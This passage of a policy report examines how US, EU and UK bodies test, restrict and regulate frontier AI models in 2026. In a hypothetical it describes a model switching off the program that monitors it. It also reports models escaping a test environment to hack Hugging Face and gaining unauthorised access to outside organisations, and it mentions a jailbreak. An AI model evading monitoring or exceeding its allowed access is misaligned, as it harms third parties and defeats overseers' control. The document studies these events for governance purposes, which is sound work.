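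CAISI became the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. It kept the job of evaluating models under voluntary agreements, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This focus is a sensible guard against speculation, but it also gives staff a reason to spend their time on dangers that are easy to reproduce. A tester can show that a model finds flaws in software by asking it to find some, but it is much harder to show in advance that a model would deceive its operators when the stakes were high.

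Lutnick added several tasks that have little to do with whether a model is safe. CAISI would compare American systems with those of adversaries, follow the adoption of foreign AI and look for hidden weaknesses in it. It would also represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

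CAISI's tasks of evaluating models and defending American companies could conflict. Suppose its testers find that an American model's safeguards fail in certain languages, and a European regulator separately asks the developer for more tests before allowing the model on the market. CAISI would have good reason to tell the regulator what it found, and also a reason to argue that the extra tests are a burden. Its remit allows it to be honest, because a test that would reveal a real weakness isn't "unnecessary". But the staff would have to make that argument to a department that wants American products sold abroad.

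| | AISI in 2023 | AISI in 2026 | US institute in 2023 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Minimise surprise from advances in AI | Give governments a scientific understanding of AI's risks | Lead federal work on AI safety and trust | Test commercial AI and help industry develop it |
| Bias | Included | Excluded | Not named | Not named |
| Loss of control | Included | Included | Not named | Not named |
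| National advantage | Expected to follow from safety | Growth given as a reason for the reform | Mentioned as a general aim | Several specific tasks |
| Power to refuse a model | None | None | None | None |

CAISI continued to test models and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI signed agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, and that the government had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's priorities. Axios described this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

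The institute's position was less secure than its workload suggested. In April the White House had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced Burns. Soon after the May agreements, the Commerce Department deleted a description of them from its website without explanation.

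### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not mention CAISI and gives the job of choosing which models to review to other agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models are powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST.

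Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies, then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom it chooses with the government. A public release would normally come later.

An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days. The President postponed signing it after companies objected to overregulation, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The cut to 30 days mainly affects evidence that takes longer to gather. Testers can run an automated hacking test in days, but a study that follows how people use a model over several weeks might not finish in time. Because the period is short and the threshold is based on hacking, the reviewers will know most about hacking, which the order already assumes is the most important danger.

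The framework is voluntary, but a company that stays out could find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner for other companies' models, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden. They also think the framework could become a foundation for stricter oversight.

It is hard to judge how well the arrangement works. The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. CISA, one of the three lead agencies, is also much weaker than it was. The administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

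### The halt to public reports

A week after the President signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public learns.

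A reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a detailed report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. But Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected to the pause on grounds of national advantage. In a letter of 26 June, he argued that open findings help American researchers and companies, and he praised CAISI's published tests of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for steering businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The aim of staying ahead of China can therefore support publication as well as secrecy, so officials can't choose between them on that basis alone.

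By November CAISI had still not resumed publishing and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It was also called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This makes it harder for anyone outside government to find out whether the testers have become more lenient. The conditions they seek and the evidence they request are now mostly secret.

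### How the government stopped three models

The American government's first refusals came from outside its AI safety institute. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive against foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both products for everyone to be sure of complying. The two use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards because it is for the public.

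In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique involved asking Fable to read some software and fix any flaws. The company said this had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find, and that it had received only verbal evidence. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new frontier models.

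This account comes from a company that had just lost its best products, and officials may have known more than they told it. But other reporting supports the view that technical findings did not decide the outcome. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities, but the decision came out of a contest for influence. Those involved included Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

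Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had built a safeguard against the jailbreak, and it agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious use. The Commerce Department kept the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The US had therefore imposed conditions on a frontier model, backed by the threat of a licence requirement, although it has ruled out licensing such models.

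OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 without a legal order requiring it to. In late June two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The US government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed but called this a poor long-term arrangement, and the government individually approved about 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.

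CAISI had a larger part this time. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the company launched the model publicly on 9 July. But CAISI had not asked for the delay, and Lutnick wanted every relevant part of government to approve the model before its release. A White House official later denied that anyone had given approval, saying "no such permission is required or granted". That is legally correct, but OpenAI had received the request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department forced a competitor's models off the market.

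### Which risks count, and who decides

In June 2026, the American government's concern with national advantage seems to have made it quicker to stop AI models, though a government that wants to win an AI race might be expected to stop fewer. Losing Fable hurt Anthropic and its customers, but officials weighed those losses against the chance that China or Russia would use the model for attacks. Because officials counted a rival's gain as an American loss, a fairly narrow jailbreak was enough to justify a very expensive decision.

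The lower threshold applied only to certain risks. Suppose testers find that a cleverly worded request makes a model reveal flaws in banking software, and that in one trial out of fifty the model switches off the program that monitors its behaviour. The second problem might be more serious, because it could affect every user and might grow worse in later models. But the NSA's test measures hacking, and export controls work by limiting who may have a technology. Officials therefore already have a reason and a legal tool to act on the first problem, but they would have to persuade the company to act on the second.

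National advantage can also be a reason to release a model. If Chinese developers already offer a model with the same abilities, restricting the American one loses customers and protects very little. After the government lifted the controls, Isaac Harris, who runs the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, said the government still had to decide how to treat equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic made a similar argument about its American competitors when it said other models could find the same flaws. The threshold therefore depends partly on what rivals can do, so a government could allow a model this year that it would have stopped last year, even though the model was no safer.

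The episode also moved the decision away from the people with the best technical knowledge. Officials and business leaders with access to the President argued over a single company's product, without a public standard or a published test. Critics also complained that the government had chosen the "trusted" companies unfairly and in secret. Elected leaders have a good claim to decide how much risk a country should accept, and a security decision may depend on intelligence that a standards agency cannot see. But a decision made this way gives developers who want to avoid the next ban more reason to cultivate allies than to improve their safety cases.

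Anthropic's treatment may instead have been political. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that dispute may have contributed to the ban. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the government also held back an OpenAI model that it said had similar capabilities. However, the government sent OpenAI a request before launch and Anthropic an order after launch. OpenAI had also been working with officials on its release since before the ban. The difference could therefore reflect timing, cooperation or favour, and two cases are too few to tell which.

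Someone who worries mainly about catastrophic misuse could still see June 2026 as progress, because a model was stopped within days over a security concern, after more than two years of safety work in which neither institute had stopped one. But a body that acts on security concerns may stop the wrong models, and may allow them back out for reasons unrelated to their safety.

### A law for CAISI

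The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated 16 June, would make CAISI a statutory body called the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its three activities would be to measure risks from AI, including risks to national and economic security, to support the exchange of information about those risks, and to "ensure continued leadership in the United States" in AI research, development and evaluation.

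The draft does not rank these activities, so leadership would have the same weight as the others. "Ensure" is also stronger than the British "have regard to". For now the effect on refusals would be small, because the bill gives the director no regulatory or enforcement power. The effect would be significant if Congress later let the same body license or block models.

Some clauses directly address the problems of 2026. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency meetings it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Other clauses leave the problems in place. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and nothing in the draft would prevent another dismissal after four days. The section would expire after five years.

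Another clause would bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer gave CAISI. Developers will probably share more if officials cannot use the information against them. But if it revealed a serious danger, CAISI could not pass the evidence to an agency with the power to act. It is unclear from the draft whether the bar would also cover what CAISI discovers by testing a model the developer provided.

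Money is another constraint. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, part of it a loan, and says AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The bill would authorise $20 million a year. A broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private auditors for frontier models. Companies would need an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to another department, because the Commerce Department's mission to create the conditions for growth could conflict with safety.

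The House science committee considered the smaller bill in late June. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends, someone will have to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take the majority. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, hopes the new Congress will pay more attention to consumer protection. That might restore attention to some of the risks to ordinary users that CAISI's task list leaves out.

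### Britain at the end of 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has moved closer to the Prime Minister. In July 2026 the government abolished the technology department and transferred AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. AISI still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of AI's risks, and doesn't mention growth or British advantage.

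AISI now sits alongside teams that do have a growth goal. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* announced an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to drive the overall strategy and unlock AI's opportunities for growth and prosperity. The move could help AISI, because its warnings now have a shorter route to the Prime Minister than they had from a separate department. But the people who hear those warnings first may also be responsible for getting more of the economy to use AI.

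On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

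This puts loss of control, which the government left out of its 2025 press release on AISI's renaming, at the centre of British policy, but it does not give anyone in Britain the power to act on it. A parliamentary committee had called for an AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come first. One argument for this order is that most frontier models come from American companies, so a British rule would work better if other countries had similar ones. The disadvantage is delay. The government's proposed inspection powers would let officials see more of what the companies do, but a bill that waits for the Compact cannot come before 2027. Until then, if AISI found a model that could escape human control, it could warn ministers and the developer, but the developer could still release the model.

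## How has the drive for simplification changed enforcement of the EU AI Act?

The AI Omnibus, a law simplifying the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Six days later, the European Commission gained the power to take a model off the market, a power that AISI and CAISI lack. The Omnibus postponed a large part of the Act but barely changed the rules on frontier models. The effect of those rules now depends on how willing the Commission is to enforce them while also trying to make Europe more competitive.

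### Two sets of rules

When people say that the EU has delayed its AI Act, they usually mean the rules on high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk because of its use. Some are stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams. Others are safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, allow for human oversight and show that the systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them.

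The other set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, whatever their use. All developers of these models must have a copyright policy, and most must document the model. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also test for dangers that could spread across the EU, reduce those dangers, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so the group generally includes frontier models.

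The high-risk rules and the model rules can apply to the same product. If a bank builds a loan-scoring tool on an OpenAI model, the bank has to follow the high-risk rules and OpenAI has to follow the model rules. A national authority would supervise the bank. The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the model rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

### From the Draghi report to the AI Omnibus

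The pressure for simplification came largely from a report that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission in September 2024. In *The future of European competitiveness*, he argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity mainly because it had missed out on digital technology. He partly blamed regulation, counting around 100 technology-focused laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

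The Commission turned his diagnosis into a programme, the Competitiveness Compass, in January 2025. The Commission promised to cut the cost of reporting by at least 25 per cent for all companies and 35 per cent for small and medium-sized ones, partly through "omnibus" laws that amend several others at once. The Compass does not bind the AI Office as section 108 binds a British regulator. But the Office is legally part of the Commission, so its staff work for the institution that made these promises.

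In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman ruled it out. In September Mario Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer, and on 19 November the Commission proposed to delay those rules.

Parliament adopted its amendments in March 2026. Negotiators failed to reach a planned deal in April because they disagreed about products already covered by EU safety rules, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal in May, and Parliament approved the final text on 16 June, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records.

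### What the Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the main high-risk requirements to fixed new dates.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

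Some effects of the delay will outlast it, because companies now have 16 more months to qualify for an exemption. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements. Frequent updates will eventually bring many such tools under the rules, and systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

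Legislators also loosened rules unrelated to the dates. They exempted machinery from the Act's main requirements, leaving the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products count as high-risk. They also weakened a duty in force since February 2025, which required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies now need only take measures to support that understanding. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, is therefore not quite right to state that nothing already in force was rolled back.

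The Omnibus also made parts of the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The developer of a general image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban just because the product has innocent uses.

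The largest addition was to the AI Office's role. The Office already supervised AI systems whose developer had also made the underlying model. It now has exclusive responsibility for these systems, including when the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. The same applies to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT would fall under the Office, while a bank's loan-scoring tool would stay with a national authority. This exclusivity has exceptions in areas such as critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts.

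For the systems it supervises, the Office can inspect premises, demand access and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover. It may also run a regulatory sandbox. When the high-risk rules begin, it will be responsible for checking certain systems before their developers can sell them, which is the closest it will come to issuing licences. Only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, could currently need this check.

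Centralising these powers should help enforcement, because few national authorities could investigate a company the size of Google on their own. It also means a strict national authority can no longer act alone against the systems concerned. The authority can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

### Was the delay necessary?

The legislators' main reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The Act states its high-risk requirements in broad terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Standards turn these into specific tests, and the law presumes a company that passes them has complied. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

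Governments were also late, and by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement would be, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. If the rules had started on time, a small company selling exam-marking software would have had to guess what might satisfy an authority that its government had not yet set up. Large companies can pay lawyers to make such guesses, so starting on time could have hurt their smaller competitors most.

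The missing standards explain only part of the Omnibus. They have no bearing on what staff should know about AI, and they are a weak reason for moving machinery permanently to another law. They also explain the final dates less well than they explain the Commission's original proposal. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these more easily, but the public will now wait until December 2027 for the rules on stand-alone systems, even if the standards are ready a year early.

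Critics can also point out that the Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025 and proposed one four months later. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal nine days before the old deadline, although the deal in May had made the change likely. Companies that prepared early spent money that competitors saved by betting on a delay, which may discourage early preparation for the next deadline. Industry experts also help to write the standards, so companies have some influence over the condition that justified the delay.

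The case for postponing the stand-alone rules was good, because enforcing them without standards or authorities would have been arbitrary. But public bodies were responsible for much of that lack of preparation, and the people the rules protect must now wait longer for protection. December 2027 will be a better test of whether industry can get deadlines moved. If the standards are ready and the rules apply on time, the delay will look like a practical fix, but a second postponement would be much harder to blame on bad planning.

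The Omnibus did not change the duties of frontier developers or the Commission's powers to enforce them, partly because developers already had guidance on how to comply. Independent experts had finished a Code of Practice in July 2025, and most of the relevant companies signed it. Legislators removed the Commission's option of approving the Code through a formal act, but developers can still rely on it once the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

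### How the Commission could stop a frontier model

A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model in the EU. To stop one, the Commission has to act itself, and each of its powers has a different condition.

| Power | What the Commission needs first |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | A stated legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Insufficient information about compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate |
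| Require safeguards (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Impose an urgent interim ban | A risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act |
| Fine the developer (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach |

The Commission would normally begin by asking for documents and other information. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office must consult the AI Board, made up of representatives from the member states, before evaluating a model.

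Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), the European Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have, so that evaluators can test it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for a company to prepare a model for particular tests. It may appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the past 12 months.

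The next step depends on Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 93* page shows that the requirement for a "serious and substantiated concern" applies only to safeguards, which the law calls mitigation measures. A separate clause covers the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and its only condition is the one the article sets for every measure, that it be "necessary and appropriate". Under a literal reading, the Commission needs more evidence to make a developer add a filter than to take the whole model off the market.

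A developer would argue that legislators cannot have intended this, and that the stricter standard must apply to the harsher measure. But the separate clauses could be deliberate, because they let the Commission withdraw a model if its developer refuses to allow an evaluation or ignores its duties altogether. A recital of the Act, which Springlex reproduces, also mentions identified systemic risks when it discusses mitigation, then lists restriction, withdrawal and recall separately. No court has yet ruled on the point. Either way, the Commission would be wise to complete an evaluation before a recall, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and it would have to defend them before the Court of Justice.

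Article 93 has another gap. One clause lets the Commission make developers follow Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and copyright, but not Article 55, which contains the duties to test for and reduce systemic risk. If a developer neglected those duties, the Commission could fine it, require safeguards after an evaluation or restrict the model, but it could not use this clause to order the developer to comply.

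Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the developer's promises binding and close the matter. This can protect the public sooner than a contested recall. How well it does so depends on how demanding the promises are, and the Commission may accept weaker ones if it worries about losing a popular model.

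The law calls all these measures "requests", but a developer that refuses one risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Unlike the new rules on AI systems, Article 101 sets no daily fine for continued refusal, so a very profitable developer might prefer a single fine to losing the European market.

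In an emergency, the Commission could skip most of this, because the July 2026 procedure lets it order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, before it opens a case. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The Commission therefore could not lawfully use this kind of ban against a developer that had broken no rule, even if its model were dangerous.

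The interim power may also be open to challenge. The Commission adopted it under provisions that allow for detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and a developer could argue that a power to ban a product is neither. If the argument succeeded, the Commission would lose its quickest way to stop a model before release.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The Act's rules for models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Instead, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. In guidance on the change in August 2026, the Commission describes these talks as "a first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers where talks are not sufficient.

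Two incidents in the summer of 2026 put this approach under strain. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained, according to 高, that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

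The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, calls the Office's earlier approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

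More than 30 developers received the August requests, which covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. But Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal talks with the Office, and the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one. The companies behind the summer's incidents may therefore have faced less formal scrutiny at first than some smaller developers.

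The Commission became firmer in September, when its spokesman warned about recalls. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October the Commission demanded information from both companies about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office made the demand after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

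In November, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month. The Commission had not announced a formal evaluation, restriction or fine.

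Legal uncertainty may explain part of the delay. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment. The Commission could answer that the companies also sell models in Europe and must assess the risks of those models, but basing its first major case on a disputed reading of the Act would be risky.

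### Has competitiveness influenced enforcement?

There is no direct evidence that the Commission has treated a frontier developer leniently for the sake of growth. It kept the model rules on schedule and used its powers within a month of getting them. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission's October draft of further rules on cases against AI systems would let each of six investigative steps restart the five-year limit on fines, to a maximum of ten years. The Commission would have little use for such a rule if it had decided to leave the industry alone.

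The Office has conflicting jobs. The European Commission says on its *European AI Office* page that the Office supports the development and adoption of trustworthy AI while protecting people against risks, but it does not rank the two. The AI Board, which the Office must consult before evaluating a model, has a similar mix of work. At its November meeting, the Board heard from the EU's envoy for industrial AI and discussed how to spread European AI among smaller companies and how to enforce the Act.

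Lenient enforcement for frontier models wouldn't clearly make Europe more competitive. Most of the developers are American, so restricting a model would deprive European businesses of a useful tool but might help European developers catch up. In an open letter to EU leaders, the Future Society, two other organisations and several researchers and members of Parliament argued that full enforcement would benefit European companies. They wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market removal. They also warned that the strictest duties depend on developers' own reports, which the EU has too little capacity to verify.

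That lack of capacity may explain the Office's caution better than any wish to protect growth. Lawfare cites a study by Pour Demain, a think tank that also signed the letter, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise models by 2030. The Omnibus says the Office must have adequate resources, but subject to the normal budget process, so the money is not guaranteed. The Office also has to supervise many more AI systems. It can recover its costs from companies that break the rules on those systems, but the rules on AI models contain no such provision. A shortage of specialists would make dialogue attractive even to officials who wanted to be strict, because the developer's engineers then do most of the work.

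Pressure for growth could still affect enforcement through this shortage, or through the choice of which cases to pursue. Under Article 93, the Commission "may" act, and it has no deadline for deciding. It can therefore leave the article unused without doing anything, whereas to repeal it, the Commission would have to publish a proposal and win the agreement of Parliament and national governments, as it did for the high-risk delay. If an official accepts a developer's answers in an informal dialogue, there is no ruling that anyone could challenge, much as there is none when the CMA chooses not to investigate a merger.

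An enforcement power can be effective even when it isn't used. A developer may fix a fault because it fears a recall, in which case dialogue has protected the public faster than litigation would. Outsiders can't distinguish this from a regulator avoiding conflict unless they know what the Office asked for and what the developer changed.

The Omnibus makes some of the AI Office's enforcement choices on AI systems visible. The Office must answer a national authority's request for action within four months, give reasons if it declines, and publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments. The articles on evaluating and restricting models have no matching requirements. Formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic would partly fill this gap, because once the Commission has opened a case that could lead to a fine, it needs a formal decision to drop it.

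## What do regulatory sandboxes and temporary waivers do to safety rules?

The AI Omnibus also changed the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited trial of a new product, sometimes with some legal requirements relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one in 2016, for financial technology. Governments now promote sandboxes as a way to support growth without permanently lowering standards, but different sandboxes have very different effects on safety rules.

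### Advice, protection from penalties, and waivers

In an advisory sandbox, regulators help companies understand the law but don't change it. The UK government launched one, the advisory AI Growth Lab, in June 2026, starting with legal services. Its announcement, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, states that taking part is not approval and that every legal requirement still applies. Applications opened in August, according to *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026).

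Other sandboxes, including those under the AI Act, keep the rules but protect participants from penalties. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, authorities cannot impose an administrative fine on a company that keeps to its agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith, though the company must still compensate anyone its experiment harms. The article also directs authorities to use their discretion in these projects "with the objective of supporting innovation", which gives them a small competitiveness mandate.

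A waiver goes further and suspends the legal requirement itself, so a company can lawfully do things in the trial that would otherwise be illegal.

Suppose a company wants hospitals to use an AI system that reads X-rays without a clinician checking the results, which British law forbids. In an advisory sandbox, regulators would explain the prohibition and perhaps suggest a version that assists a radiologist. With protection from penalties, the company could test the system under an agreed plan without risking a fine for an honest mistake, but it would have to satisfy the law before selling it. With a waiver, a hospital could use the system to read patients' scans without a clinician checking the results.

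### Britain's planned powers

The Regulating for Growth Bill, which would also strengthen the growth duty, would let ministers suspend or modify legislation for a trial. *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the government's guidance for businesses, describes the intended process. Ministers identify a law that blocks an innovation and legislate for a sandbox. Companies of any size then apply, agree safeguards and test their product on real customers. The government studies the results and decides whether to seek a permanent change in the law. The guidance's examples include autonomous ships, medicines and AI.

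In October 2025, the UK's technology department (DSIT) proposed a statutory AI Growth Lab to run sandboxes for AI. *AI Growth Lab* (2025) invites interest from start-ups, large British companies, public bodies and "global AI developers". An Act would let ministers create each sandbox by secondary legislation, perhaps one for AI agents in professional services and another for robots in factories. Each company would get a licence specifying its safeguards and restrictions, and the Lab could end a trial at any time.

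DSIT left open whether a single government body or the existing regulators would run the trials. Under the first option, the regulators would sit on an oversight committee and help design and monitor the trials, but the central Lab would supervise the trials. Malcolm Dowden, a technology lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech*, recalls a suggestion in the government's earlier AI action plan that an overly cautious regulator might lose functions to a body more willing to take risks. A central Lab could have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because it might relax a rule that the regulator would never have relaxed.

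The department's most persuasive example is an AI system that reads X-rays. Regulations on medical radiation require a registered professional to take responsibility for each exposure and for interpreting the result. The Prime Minister's Office says that nearly 750,000 imaging cases went unreported for more than four weeks in the past year, and that each four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around ten per cent. If an AI system reads scans as well as a radiologist, requiring a human may be causing deaths by delaying treatment.

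A hospital can measure the system's accuracy without a waiver by running it alongside a radiologist and comparing their answers. A waiver adds evidence about what happens when nobody checks its answers, including how much time the hospital saves and whether staff notice when the system starts to fail. A waiver therefore makes most sense after the comparison has gone well.

### Which rules are off limits?

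DSIT proposed "red lines" that no sandbox could cross, and intended them to include safety provisions, consumer and worker protections, fundamental rights and intellectual property. But the radiation regulations in the department's own example are safety provisions, since they exist to protect patients. Either that example crosses a red line, or DSIT uses "safety provisions" to mean something narrower than rules made for safety.

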